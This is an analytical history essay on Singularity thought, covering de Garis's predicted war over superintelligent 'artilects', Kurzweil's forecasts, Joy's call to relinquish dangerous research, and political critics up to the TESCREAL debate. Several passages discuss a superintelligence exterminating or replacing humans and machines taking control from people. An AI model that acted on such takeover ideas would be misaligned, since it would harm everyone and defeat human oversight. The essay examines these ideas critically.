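De Garis based his expectation of "gigadeath", or billions of dead, on a graph of deaths in three wars: 1 million in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. If deaths kept multiplying at that rate, a war around 2090 would kill roughly ten billion people. But the trend depends on which wars he chose. The Taiping Rebellion in China, which killed at least 20 million people in the 1850s and 1860s, doesn't fit it, and no war since 1945 has come close to the death toll of the Second World War. The graph also provides no evidence about whether a war will happen.

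De Garis took the even division of opinion as a sign of a bitter conflict to come. When he asked audiences at his talks to vote, he expected about 10% to be Cosmists, but usually got between 40% and 60%. Yet he also reported that most people felt strongly both ways, and people who are torn are unlikely to fight for either side. He also didn't expect the split to last, since he thought fear would turn most people into Terrans.

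De Garis argued that economic and military rivalry would make AI almost impossible to stop, but his main scenario requires nearly every government to ban it. The war also depends on timing. In his glossary, he conceded that there would be no time for an artilect war if artilects went from the first signs of intelligence to a runaway explosion in less than about five years. If the transition took long enough, people might adapt. Suppose the war depends on five conditions: that artilects are possible, that they arise at the right speed, that governments ban them, that the Cosmists escape and arm themselves, and that neither side backs down. If each has a 70% chance given the ones before it, the chance of war is about 17%, which is alarming but far from his "almost certain".

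His Terrans also have less reason to fight than he supposed. Suppose they care only about the eight billion people now alive, and a war would certainly prevent artilects. Killing five million Cosmists would then save lives on balance if the chance of artilects exterminating everyone was above about 0.06%. A war that killed four billion people would save lives only if that chance was above 50%. So the more firmly the Terrans believe in gigadeath, the less reason they have to strike first. They might still attack if they also counted future generations, or if they wrongly expected a quick victory, as people have at the start of many wars.

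De Garis listed eight possible ways to avoid the war, including one in which the artilects leave. He called that plausible, but said that responsible Terran leaders would never accept the risk. His friends could take some comfort from this, because leaders who refuse to risk humanity's survival also have grounds to avoid a war of that size.

### If the new mind had no use for us

When he was an Externalist, Yudkowsky would have said it was right to create a superior mind that had no use for humans, provided that the mind discovered what is right and acted on it. In his view, if such a mind then got rid of humans, it would be because that was the right thing to do. He would have considered an artilect a failure if it killed people the way people swat mosquitoes, without having discovered anything about right and wrong.

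A thoroughgoing Cosmist would say yes even if the artilect were wrong about morality, because its greatness makes it worth creating. Yudkowsky's "Shiva-Singularity" of 2000, in which humanity dies creating something better, comes close to this view. De Garis couldn't quite say yes. When he asked himself whether he would continue if he were certain that billions would die, his "cold Cosmist side" chose to push ahead, but the rest of him found the idea "totally repulsive". He concluded that he would have to live with the dilemma.

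A mind guided by Goertzel's principle of Voluntary Joyous Growth would have a reason, though not an absolute one, to leave people alone, because their choices count even if they are useless to anyone else. A mind guided by plain Joyous Growth, to which he also felt drawn, could replace people. He thought that leaving the universe a legacy of joy, growth and choice was "a lot more important" than whether the human race lasted for millions of years. He saw beauty in a species that decides its time has come and ends itself gracefully, which he called the "Tao of Speciecide". He admitted he was being deliberately outrageous, and said he would never act against his own species.

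He required that the species *want* to go. But a species doesn't make choices, and its members would disagree. Even if nine people in ten voted to make way for something better, the tenth would not have consented.

The three views also differ about a brilliant mind that feels nothing. Goertzel would count it as a loss if such a mind replaced creatures capable of joy, however many new patterns it made. De Garis expected artilects to be conscious, but he worshipped their knowledge, power and immortality, which a mind might have without feeling anything. An Externalist would not know whether feeling matters, and would build the machine to find out.

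## Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy: a trend to guide or technologies to give up

De Garis expected people to fight over whether to build minds greater than their own, but the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected people to become such minds by adding machinery to their brains until it did most of the thinking. Most readers meet Kurzweil's version of the Singularity first. According to Time, his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* was a best-seller, and he later became the subject of two documentaries. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, believed Kurzweil's forecasts and was horrified by them. In 2000 he proposed giving up some of the research that would make them come true.

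### How progress is supposed to compound

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that whatever evolution produces at one stage becomes a tool for the next, so each stage takes less time than the last. He treats technology as a continuation of the same process. The first cells took billions of years to appear, *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands, and the World Wide Web took less than ten. He also describes a second feedback loop, in which people spend more on a technology as it gets cheaper.

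Kurzweil argues that as each method reaches its limits, another takes over. He plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculators and computers built during the twentieth century. They used five successive methods: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. Moore's law, the trend in the number of transistors on a chip, covers only the fifth method.

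He made a bolder claim about technology as a whole. He wrote that its rate of progress doubles about every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. To see how this works, call that rate one year of progress per year. It rises to two by 2010, four by 2020 and 1,024 by 2100. If it rises smoothly, the progress made in *t* years is

(10 / ln 2) × (2^(*t*/10) − 1).

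| Years after 2000 | Rate of progress | Years of progress, with the rate rising smoothly | Years of progress, counting each decade at its final rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 14 | 20 |
| 25 | 5.7 | 67 | 100 |
| 50 | 32 | 447 | 620 |
| 100 | 1,024 | about 14,800 | about 20,500 |

Kurzweil's two best-known figures, a century of progress in 25 years and 20,000 years of progress in 100, match the last column, which is somewhat exaggerated. He also thought the doublings were speeding up, which would raise the totals. Either way, half of the century's progress comes in the 2090s, so the 20,000-year figure depends mostly on doublings that are still far off.

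In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) also said that people would make twenty years of progress in fourteen years, and then another twenty in seven. The historian Michael Bess objects in *Appendix L*, a supplement to one of his books, that such growth can't continue in practice and that the reasoning "quickly veers into the absurd". If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. But if the rate doubles every decade, the intervals shrink more slowly than that. By the formula above, successive twenty-year portions take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and progress stays finite at every date.

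A more serious problem is that nobody knows how to measure progress. The number of calculations a thousand dollars buys is easy to check, but Kurzweil also claims that the first twenty years of the twentieth century saw more advancement than the whole of the nineteenth, and there is no unit for comparing aeroplanes with railways and anaesthetics. Where there is a unit, the law's record outside computing is mixed. It has done well for DNA sequencing, one of Kurzweil's main examples, where the cost of reading a human genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to around $1,000 or less. Its record on economic growth is poor. In 2001 Kurzweil expected the growth rate to keep doubling about every decade, which would have raised American growth from around 4% a year in the late 1990s to 16% by 2020, but it has averaged roughly 2% since 2000.

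### 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil based his dates on an estimate of the brain's computing power. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. By 2005 he was using half that figure, 10¹⁶, and expected supercomputers to reach it around the end of the decade. Japan's K computer reached it in 2011.

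Kurzweil knew that hardware wasn't enough, and he thought the software would come mainly from scanning the brain and copying its methods. Eventually, billions of robots the size of blood cells would do the scanning from inside the brain's capillaries. He expected effective models of every brain region by the mid-2020s, which researchers did not achieve. But he had also suggested letting computers read all of the world's literature, which is much closer to how today's language models learn.

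From this he concluded that machines would reach human intelligence by the end of the 2020s. Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil's predictions* quotes him giving 2029 as the year an AI passes a valid Turing test by conversing so well that judges take it for a person. He predicted the Singularity for 2045.

Kurzweil uses "Singularity" to mean very fast technological change. In answers to questions about the book, he says it arrives when people without enhancements can no longer follow technical progress. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* summarizes how he chose the date. He rejects the early 2030s because intelligence won't yet have expanded enough, and picks the mid-2040s because he expects the computers made each year by then to have a billion times the power of all human intelligence today. If the world spends a trillion dollars a year on computers, a thousand dollars would have to buy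 as much computing as all human brains together.

Kurzweil could have chosen a different multiple of human intelligence to mark the Singularity. If computing power doubles every year, it grows about a thousandfold in ten years. Requiring a million times human intelligence would therefore move the Singularity to about 2035, and requiring a trillion times would move it to about 2055. Kurzweil also expects machines to redesign themselves ever faster once they reach the human level. I. J. Good and Yudkowsky would ask why the Singularity should take another sixteen years after that point.

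Futurism reports that Kurzweil claims 86% of 147 predictions he has made since the 1990s were correct. He graded them himself, and forecasters can be unintentionally generous when they judge their own predictions.

### Understanding instead of acting

Yudkowsky used "Singularitarian" to mean someone who acts to make a Singularity more likely. Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* redefines the word as someone who "understands the Singularity and has reflected on its meaning" for their own life. This definition doesn't require a person to do anything, or even to want a Singularity. Joy would qualify, since he understood the idea, thought hard about it and decided that people should give up the technologies leading to it.

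Kurzweil's reflections led him to take large numbers of supplements. He thought people could use existing medicine to survive until biotechnology slowed their ageing, and then use biotechnology to survive until nanotechnology stopped it. He stressed that these were personal views, not a doctrine.

Kurzweil called the Singularity "the goal of our civilization". He argued that evolution moves towards more intelligence, beauty and love, qualities that people attribute to God in infinite amounts, and that the purpose of life is to evolve. One can agree that evolution moves in this direction without accepting that as the purpose of life. And if civilization is going to reach the goal anyway, it is hard to see what the goal requires anyone to do.

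Kurzweil came close to saying that it would. He wrote that even two world wars had failed to make "the slightest dent" in the pace of technology. Yet he also wrote that small delays could condemn millions of people to suffering and death. He shared More's dislike of "passive" Singularitarians, which the two had discussed in 2002.

These statements are compatible if the overall trend is much more reliable than its parts. Kurzweil compares technology to a gas, whose temperature and pressure physicists can predict even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule. Similarly, a regulator who delays a heart drug may cause many deaths without affecting the trend at all. People can therefore still choose which uses of a technology come first, how well they prepare for its dangers, and who benefits.

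But people, unlike molecules, can sometimes agree to all move in one direction. The world wars are also a poor test, because governments at war spend more on technology. One of the computers on Kurzweil's chart, for example, was built to break German codes. To find out whether people can stop a technology, one has to look at cases where they tried.

Kurzweil advised merging with the machines, building defences and regulating narrowly. He expected merging to prevent a conflict between humans and AI by removing the distinction between them. Tiny robots in the brain would connect its neurons to computers, and the artificial part of a person's intelligence would double in power every year while the biological part stayed the same. The new intelligences would act as "transcendent servants" to people who declined to merge.

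Kurzweil's timetable makes this less reassuring. He expects machines to reach the human level by 2029, but he doesn't expect the artificial part of people's minds to predominate until the 2030s, so separate machines may be ahead of merged people for some years. Merging may also not keep people in charge for long. If the artificial part equals the brain in 2035 and doubles every year, it does 99.9% of the thinking by 2045. The merged person will then care about other people only if the artificial part does, so somebody still has to work out how to give a machine the right goals.

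### Joy's case for giving some research up

Joy had helped to write the software on which much of the early internet ran, and he insisted that he was no Luddite. In the autumn of 1998 he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar and heard him argue that people would become robots or fuse with them. Kurzweil gave Joy part of his next book, which quoted a passage about intelligent machines. In one of its scenarios, people let machines make more and more decisions because machines decide better, until switching them off would amount to suicide. In another, a small elite controls the machines and no longer needs anybody else. Joy then learned that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. It disturbed Joy that he saw some merit in the reasoning.

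Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for the magazine Wired, argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics are more dangerous than the weapons of the twentieth century. His argument runs as follows:

1. The products of these technologies can copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but one robot or microbe can become billions.
2. Small groups will be able to use them. A nuclear weapon takes rare materials and secret information, whereas the new technologies will take only knowledge, which anyone can copy.
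3. Companies are developing them for profit, under competitive pressure, and there is "no profit in publicizing the dangers".
4. Defences will come too late or be as dangerous as the threat. For example, an artificial immune system for the whole biosphere might attack the biosphere. Fleeing into space would leave most people behind, and the danger might follow those who left.
5. People should therefore limit the development of the most dangerous technologies, "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

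This last step is *relinquishment*. Joy's example was the United States, which gave up biological weapons without waiting for anyone else because it had realized that they were hard to create but would be easy for others to copy. International treaties against biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993.

Joy used the atomic bomb as a warning. Physicists began work on it because they feared Hitler would get one, but they carried on after Germany had surrendered. They had at one stage calculated a three-in-a-million chance that the first test would set fire to the atmosphere. In 1946 the United Nations failed to adopt a plan for international control, and an arms race followed. Joy concluded that people should decide whether to pursue a project before it gathers momentum.

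Joy admitted that relinquishment would be hard to enforce. Inspectors would have to check commercial laboratories on an unprecedented scale, companies would need new protection for their secrets, and everyone would lose some privacy. Scientists would have to take something like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it.

Joy's best example, the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, is weaker than he made it sound. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme, and the treaty still has no inspection system. Even so, biological weapons never became a normal part of armies' arsenals, and relatively few people learned to make them. A ban that one government evades may still keep a weapon away from thousands of small groups, Joy's main worry.

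Brown and Duguid compared the debate to the 1950s, when enthusiasts predicted a nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists predicted nuclear apocalypse. Neither prediction came true, which is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts. But the world came close to nuclear war more than once, so the pessimists had reason to worry.

### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil agreed with Joy about the dangers, and often defended him against people who thought the technologies were impossible. The two men disagreed about what to give up. Kurzweil (2003), in *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, told Congress that nobody could stop nanotechnology as a field, because it is the result of hundreds of small, harmless steps in miniaturization. Stopping them all would mean stopping nearly all technology, which would require "a Brave New World totalitarian scenario".

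Kurzweil also argued that a broad ban would drive the research underground, a fear reflected in Yudkowsky's earlier principle of Nonsuppression. Terrorists would then have the expertise, while responsible scientists would lack the tools to protect people from them. Patients would also go without treatments. Kurzweil thought Joy's essay was effective because it imagined future weapons attacking "today's unprepared world", whereas he expected defences to improve along with the weapons.

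Kurzweil cited the response to computer viruses as evidence. People once feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, but programmers responded to each new one, and the damage has stayed small compared with the benefits of computers. He expected people to work even harder to stop anything deadly. To the objection that an artificial immune system might attack what it was protecting, he answered that nobody would choose to live without a natural one because of autoimmune disease.

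Both comparisons leave out Joy's main point, that one accident could be fatal to everyone. Programmers could learn from thousands of attacks because none of them was, and an autoimmune disease kills one patient rather than the whole biosphere. Kurzweil thought it premature to build specific defences against nanotechnology, since people had only a general idea of what they would face. Waiting is reasonable if people would survive the first serious accident.

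He was more convincing about biology, which he considered the most urgent danger. He pointed out that a terrorist can develop a new virus without a regulator's approval, while scientists need approval for a treatment. He wanted faster approval for defences and much more money for antiviral drugs that would work against many viruses.

Kurzweil also accepted some relinquishment, as long as it was "fine-grained". He endorsed a Foresight Institute guideline that nobody should build machines able to copy themselves in the natural environment, and he mentioned a ban on machines that carry their own instructions for copying. In Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture", each machine must get those instructions from a secure central server. Kurzweil conceded that such rules would probably prevent accidents but not sabotage, because a determined opponent could give the machines enough memory to store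 the instructions. He noted how easily people had broken the copy protection on music.

Kurzweil wanted regulators to oversee the work and the police to use computers to watch for people misusing it. This weakens his charge that relinquishment leads to totalitarianism, since his own plan also involves considerable surveillance. Joy never proposed to end whole fields. He thought rice with added vitamin A was probably a good thing, and spoke of relinquishing "certain" technologies without listing them. In his essay he explains well why some knowledge may be too dangerous to spread, but he is vague about which knowledge he means.

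### Fewer attackers or better defences

A hypothetical example shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a million people know how to make a deadly plague, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of releasing one in any year. On average, there would be one attack a year. Now suppose a ban leaves only 10,000 people with the knowledge, but they are the irresponsible ones Kurzweil worried about, and each is ten times as likely to release a plague. There would then be an average of one attack every ten years.

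So driving research underground can make the remaining researchers much more dangerous and still reduce the number of attacks. Kurzweil's case therefore depends on the defences that open research allows. If the ban leaves people with no defences, open research is safer only when its defences stop more than nine in ten attacks. If they stop 99 in a hundred, one plague gets through every century, compared with one every decade under the ban.

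For ordinary epidemics, that would be a strong argument for openness. If a single plague could kill everyone, neither policy would be enough, and people would need both fewer attackers and better defences. Joy and Kurzweil came to agree on at least one such case. In October 2005 they jointly objected in the New York Times to the publication of the full genome of the 1918 influenza virus and called for a huge programme to develop defences against viruses.

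This comparison fits superintelligent AI badly. An AI strong enough to restrain another AI may need restraining itself, whereas a vaccine doesn't become more dangerous as it gets better at fighting a virus.

Governments mostly followed Kurzweil. *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), the record of the House Science Committee hearing where he testified, shows that the committee was considering a bill on nanotechnology research. By the end of that year, Congress had authorized billions of dollars for such research.

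### A school, and two dates that stayed put

Kurzweil later co-founded Singularity University in California with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. It taught its first students in 2009, although a Porsche profile of Kurzweil dates the founding to 2008. It offered courses on AI, robotics and other fast-moving technologies, largely to entrepreneurs and executives, and was not a university in the usual sense. It taught people to anticipate the trend and use it, as Kurzweil had done when timing his inventions, whereas Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute had set out to build the machine that would cause a Singularity.

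In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept his predictions of human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity by 2045, and Porsche's 2025 profile gives the same dates. The 2029 date looked extreme when he proposed it in 1999, but it no longer does. The 2045 date may be too late. If machines reach the human level in 2029 and then improve themselves within months, as Yudkowsky expects, Kurzweil will have correctly dated human-level AI, even though progress did not follow the smooth curve he based the prediction on.

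## Political critics: who decides and who benefits

While Kurzweil and Joy argued about which technologies people should build, the sociologist James Hughes, who taught at Trinity College in Connecticut, thought transhumanists were neglecting politics. He wanted to know who would make such decisions and who would gain from them. In January 2002 he asked the Extropians to comment on a draft essay. In *The Politics of Transhumanism*, Hughes (2002) traced the movement to "white, male, affluent, American Internet culture" and urged it to give up the militant libertarianism that came with that culture. He had recently joined the World Transhumanist Association and said he based that decision on the essay's conclusions.

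### A Second Coming for libertarians

Hughes kept his main charge in a revised version that March, *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*. He called the Singularity a *deus ex machina* and argued that it appeals to libertarians, who distrust governments, because, like the Second Coming, it "does not require any specific collective action". He also thought it would raise a "techno-savvy elite while most likely wiping out everybody else", so an Extropian's best chance was to keep up with the latest technology and become posthuman in time.

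His best evidence for the second part was a remark by the roboticist Hans Moravec, whom he described as a board member of the Extropians' institute. When a critic asked about the social effects of robots that surpass people, Moravec answered that those effects were largely irrelevant, because people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket".

Hughes's evidence for the first part of his charge was a poll of the Extropians from February and March 2002. In it, 56% called themselves libertarians or anarchists, and the average date given for the next great upheaval was 2017. But Hughes had made the charge before the poll, and the poll doesn't show that one belief explains the other. He would have needed to check whether the libertarians were more likely to expect an upheaval than the 18% who were liberal or further left. The poll question also covered any "major breakthrough or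 shakeup", which for some respondents meant a medical advance.

### Regulation, safety and equal access

Hughes wanted a "democratic transhumanism" that would welcome the same technologies and have governments make them safe, effective and available to everyone. At the end of *The Politics of Transhumanism*, he argued that only "publicly accountable state regulation" could reassure a nervous public. He complained that transhumanists instead offered "Panglossian assurances" that everything would work itself out in the Singularity. He pointed out that trade unions are less likely to fight automation if workers can count on retraining and a safety net. In his view, regulation would slow innovation at first but help it later, because fewer people would try to stop new technologies.

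Hughes's model was a fictional history of the future by Warren Wagar, in which a world government weighs the advantages and disadvantages of each genetic enhancement and decides whether to allow, subsidize or ban it. The government introduces enhancements slowly enough for most of humanity to advance together. Hughes also discussed a guaranteed income, which the science-fiction writer Damien Broderick had defended as an inheritance. Broderick reasoned that past generations built the economy that made robots possible, so all their descendants should share in what the robots produce.

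Hughes developed these ideas in his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), where he argued that all self-aware persons, human or not, should have rights, and that public health systems should help people pay for enhancements. Reason's *Trans-Human Expressway*, a libertarian review, called the book "remarkably interesting yet wrongheaded". The reviewer agreed with Hughes that political divisions would increasingly be over biotechnology instead of between left and right. Utne's *The Next Digital Divide* gives an example from India, where abortion opponents were on the same side as feminists who wanted to restrict ultrasound scans for fear of female infanticide.

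Hughes's policies suit technologies that arrive one at a time. A regulator can test a drug on a few thousand people, withdraw it if it harms them, and subsidize it if it works. If a superintelligence can take over within hours, as Yudkowsky expected, nobody can withdraw it, so regulators would have to act before anyone switches it on. Subsidies for equal access might be unnecessary if the superintelligence treated everyone well, and would not help if it didn't. Hughes's programme fits much better if change is gradual, as More and Hanson expected.

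### "Knitting sweaters"

Yudkowsky replied to the January draft within two hours. He answered the claim that the Singularity needs no collective action by asking, "What are we doing here at the Singularity Institute, knitting sweaters?" He said that Hughes was attacking the wrong people, since those working for a Singularity were separate from the Extropians and included progressives such as Broderick and Goertzel. He added that the Institute's publications, the Singularitarian Principles and *Creating Friendly AI* all contradicted the idea that only an elite would benefit. He could think of only two people who had wanted to save only themselves. One was den Otter, whose lack of interest in group action had pushed him to the margins.

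In a message that Yudkowsky quotes, Hughes called the Institute's work constructive and wished he had paid more attention to it. He had ignored it because he found no political viewpoint in it. Yudkowsky agreed that there wasn't one. He regarded human politics as "a temporary means to a transhuman end" and thought any later form of organization would be for the transhumans to decide.

Hughes also distinguished two kinds of believers in a coming paradise. Pre-millennialists expect most people to perish while the chosen few are saved, whereas post-millennialists think they have to build the paradise through hard work. He put Yudkowsky in the second group, which in effect withdraws the charge in Yudkowsky's case, because people who have to build something need to act together. Yet the March version kept both the *deus ex machina* and the elite.

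Hughes had also written that Extropians dismiss the dangers of new technology as easy to fix or worth the reward. Yudkowsky replied that he had been the most worried person in the list's debate on runaway nanotechnology. This was true, and by then he had written a book on how to keep an AI benevolent. But his worry about nanotechnology was also his reason for accepting the risks of AI, so Hughes's criticism was partly right.

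### A share and a say

The texts show that Yudkowsky didn't want a Singularity for the few. He made Globalism, which ruled out a private Singularity, part of the definition of a Singularitarian because he wrote that without it people might end up "being correctly called Nazis". But Globalism didn't require that anyone benefit. Someone who expected a superintelligence to exterminate everybody could still qualify, provided they expected to die too. The hope that everyone would benefit was part of only Apotheosis, which members were free to reject.

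Hughes's criticism is stronger as a complaint about who decides. The Singularitarians did organize, but as a small group of volunteers, and the Plan of 2000 called for them to oppose or evade regulation. Yudkowsky listed "no interference from politicians" among the conditions for the safest path. He did see an ethical problem in leaving "the average guy" out of humanity's victory. He called it "somewhat moot" because the public would hear about the Singularity anyway, but that would not give the public a part in the decision.

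Suppose a team believes that its AI has an 80% chance of giving everyone endless life and a 20% chance of killing everyone. Either way, everyone gets the same outcome. But if 70% of the world's people would refuse the gamble, an equal share in the outcome gives them no way to stop it.

Yudkowsky could answer that a Friendly AI would respect each person's choices and so leave people freer than any government does. But that answer is about life after a successful launch, and the 70% object to the launch itself. His later proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, comes closer to giving everyone a say, but the AI works out what people would want, and nobody votes on whether to launch it.

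### Carrico and the superlatives

Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric in California, thought that the trouble lay in the way transhumanists talked. Carrico (2007), in *A Superlative Schema*, argued that they take ordinary political aims and inflate them into something like the attributes of God:

| Attribute of God | What futurists promise | Ordinary counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing everything | Superintelligence | Well-supported belief, including scientific consensus |
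| Being able to do anything | "Supercapacitation", especially very long life | Health care that people consent to |
| Perfect goodness | Superabundance | Public investment and private enterprise for the general welfare |

In his view, the promises in the middle column get their emotional force from the first column and any practical meaning they have from the third. "Superlongevity", for example, has no definite meaning apart from actual medicine, which depends on budgets, trials and consent. But people who hope to escape death altogether may lose interest in who pays for the clinics.

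He made the political objection more directly in *democracy at thetranshumapalooza* (2007). He accused transhumanists of treating progress as technical abilities that accumulate by themselves and will eventually let people "circumvent the impasse of stakeholder-politics". Even if machines could make almost anything at almost no cost, somebody would still own the designs, the land and the energy supply, and people would still have to argue about who gets them.

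A reader signing as "Utilitarian" gave a detailed Singularitarian reply in the comments under Carrico's summary of his critique. Utilitarian agreed that literal immortality is impossible, that nanotechnology enthusiasts pay too little attention to politics, and that some AI researchers had been overconfident for years. But Utilitarian saw nothing transcendental in the idea that a machine might go through a period of rapid self-improvement, which is a claim about how a process behaves and can be examined without mentioning God.

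Utilitarian also suspected that part of the disagreement was about democracy itself, which Carrico seemed to value for its own sake and Utilitarian valued for its results. This is probably the central disagreement. If having a say in decisions matters only because it tends to produce good outcomes, a team that could guarantee a good outcome would wrong nobody by acting alone, but if people are entitled to a say, the team would wrong them even if everything went well. No team can guarantee a good outcome, so even someone who cares only about results has a reason to want outside checks.

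Carrico wanted people to focus on present needs, but present decisions often depend on forecasts. An anonymous commenter under the schema gave the example of choosing between saving five-year-olds and fifty-year-olds. If a five-year-old can expect another 75 years and a fifty-year-old another 30, saving the child gains 2.5 times as many years. A 10% chance that medicine lets the child live another thousand years instead raises the ratio to about 5.6. Carrico replied that he had nothing against foresight, as long as forecasts start from present conditions and allow for many possible futures and many people's aims. That rule is sensible, but it doesn't settle what to do when one possible future is far more important than the others.

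Carrico was also dissatisfied with democratic transhumanism. In *james hughes flogs for robot cult* (2009), he quoted Hughes as writing that automation can free people from work, "but we need collective action to get there". Carrico treated Hughes's movement as a more progressive version of what he called the Robot Cult. Hughes thought transhumanism could acquire better politics, but Carrico saw no need for people with good politics to become transhumanists.

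### Is it a religion?

Evidence supports the comparison with religion. Yudkowsky described Apotheosis as "the Grand Prize, the true Utopia", a life without end, and Kurzweil said that evolution moves towards qualities people attribute to God. In *Transhumanism*, the anthropologist Abou Farman (2022) describes Jon Bialecki's research on Mormon transhumanists. Bialecki suggests that Mormonism and transhumanism "rhyme", since both include raising the dead and humans becoming gods.

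Yudkowsky told Hughes that the paper he cited for the religious origins of the Singularity, by John Bozeman, mentioned the idea only in passing and offered no support for the link. He added that stories about winged angels didn't stop the Wright brothers from flying, and that people had always wanted to fly and eventually found a way. In the Principles, he asked Singularitarians with religious motives to mention them "at most once".

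Hughes seems to have accepted some of this. In January he wrote that the *roots* of the idea were in religious longing for a new age. By March he wrote that its *popularity* owed something to such longings, and that belief in the Singularity was unique among movements of this kind in resting on "rational, scientific argument". He never thought the comparison was an insult, and admitted to feeling the longing himself. Ten years later, in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, he called transhumanism a modern expression of ancient hopes that people could once express only through religion, magic and spiritual practice.

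A shared longing is not evidence for or against the forecast. Utilitarian pointed out that people take homeopathic remedies and antibiotics for similar reasons, though only antibiotics work. Another of Carrico's readers replied that nobody inside the movement could examine the arguments impartially because it was a cult, by which the reader meant a group with an unchallengeable leader. As evidence, the reader recalled that in 2004 a contributor to the Singularitarians' mailing list had said he "almost destroyed the world last Christmas" by trying to code an AI. Apparently nobody there found this odd. Utilitarian agreed that the danger had been practically zero, but said that Kurzweil, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Goertzel and Moravec had no single leader and did criticize one another.

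How believers respond to being wrong is a fairer test of the charge. Yudkowsky abandoned Externalism, admitted it publicly and eventually reversed his view on haste, which cult leaders don't usually do. On the other hand, believers still expect a Singularity after a long series of predicted dates has passed. Missed dates would discredit a prophecy, but people can reasonably keep a forecast if they had good grounds for it that didn't depend on the dates.

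Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, interprets the hope that machines will replace humanity as an extension of Christian ideas of apocalypse and salvation. Farman finds this reading incomplete because it leaves out the new technologies, philosophies and kinds of person that transhumanism has produced. He is more troubled by transhumanism's values, because he thinks transhumanists prize only the kind of intelligence that a computer can reproduce and see everyone else's way of life as something to leave behind.

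He also reports that Anya Bernstein, who studied transhumanists in Russia, found their approach more collective and more concerned with family than the American one. So a person can hope for a life beyond human limits without being a libertarian, and the link Hughes noticed may have more to do with California than with the Singularity.

### The TESCREAL thesis

In 2024, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a broader accusation in their paper *The TESCREAL Bundle*. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Rationalism here means the community that Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning. Effective altruists try to use evidence to do as much good as they can, and longtermists hold that our effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations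 in ethics.

Gebru and Torres argue that these movements grew out of twentieth-century eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children, and that they still rank people by intelligence. In their account, the same ideas drive companies to build artificial general intelligence, and the promise of a utopia or the fear of extinction distracts from the people whom AI already harms, many of whom are poor or belong to minorities. They want engineers to build systems for defined tasks, because nobody can properly test a machine that is supposed to do everything.

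Ozy Brennan's essay *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, in the magazine Asterisk, accepts part of this. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, yet both assume that human minds aren't unique and that AI will largely determine the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whom a medieval peasant would see as agreeing about nearly everything. Outsiders can use the label to see such shared assumptions.

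But Brennan accuses Torres of confusing the assumptions behind a conversation with the beliefs of everyone in it. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Torres fears that longtermists will sacrifice living people for trillions of possible ones. Brennan answers that in practice their big donors also pay to help people alive today, and that most longtermists refuse to follow their strangest arguments to the end. Longtermists put AI ahead of climate change because they think AI is more likely to cause extinction, so Brennan considers this dispute mainly a disagreement about facts.

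The meaning of "Singularitarian" is again unclear here. Brennan defines the view as the belief that people will create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Under that definition, as under Kurzweil's, Bill Joy is a Singularitarian. Yudkowsky's definition covers only activists who work for a Singularity. It would now exclude Yudkowsky himself, unless working to make a Singularity safe while demanding a halt still counts as working for one.

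### Which links are on record?

The personal links between the movements in the bundle are well documented. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both subscribed to the Extropians list. Yudkowsky went on to found the rationalist community, and Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* became a source for longtermism. Goertzel, who had worked with Yudkowsky's Institute, wrote a cosmist manifesto. Gebru and Torres are right that these movements overlap, but shared members don't prove that the movements share one set of values.

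The link to eugenics through Julian Huxley is partly documented. Huxley was a eugenicist, and his 1957 essay "Transhumanism" called on the human species to "transcend itself". The essay's main concern is the "depth and wholeness of the inner life". According to Farman, it doesn't mention space travel or reproductive technology, though Huxley speculated about such things elsewhere.

How the idea got from Huxley to the Extropians is much less clear. Robert Ettinger, the founder of cryonics, wrote about "transhumanity" in 1972 without citing Julian Huxley, though he spent several pages on Huxley's brother Aldous. Hughes's 2002 history of the word starts in 1966 and leaves Huxley out. Later transhumanists claimed Huxley as a forerunner, but that is weak evidence that they learned from him. Bostrom's history also claims the Marquis de Condorcet, who expected science to end inequality, and Benjamin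 Franklin. The idea of an intelligence explosion came through Turing, Good and Vinge, so the case for eugenic roots is weaker for Singularitarianism than for transhumanism.

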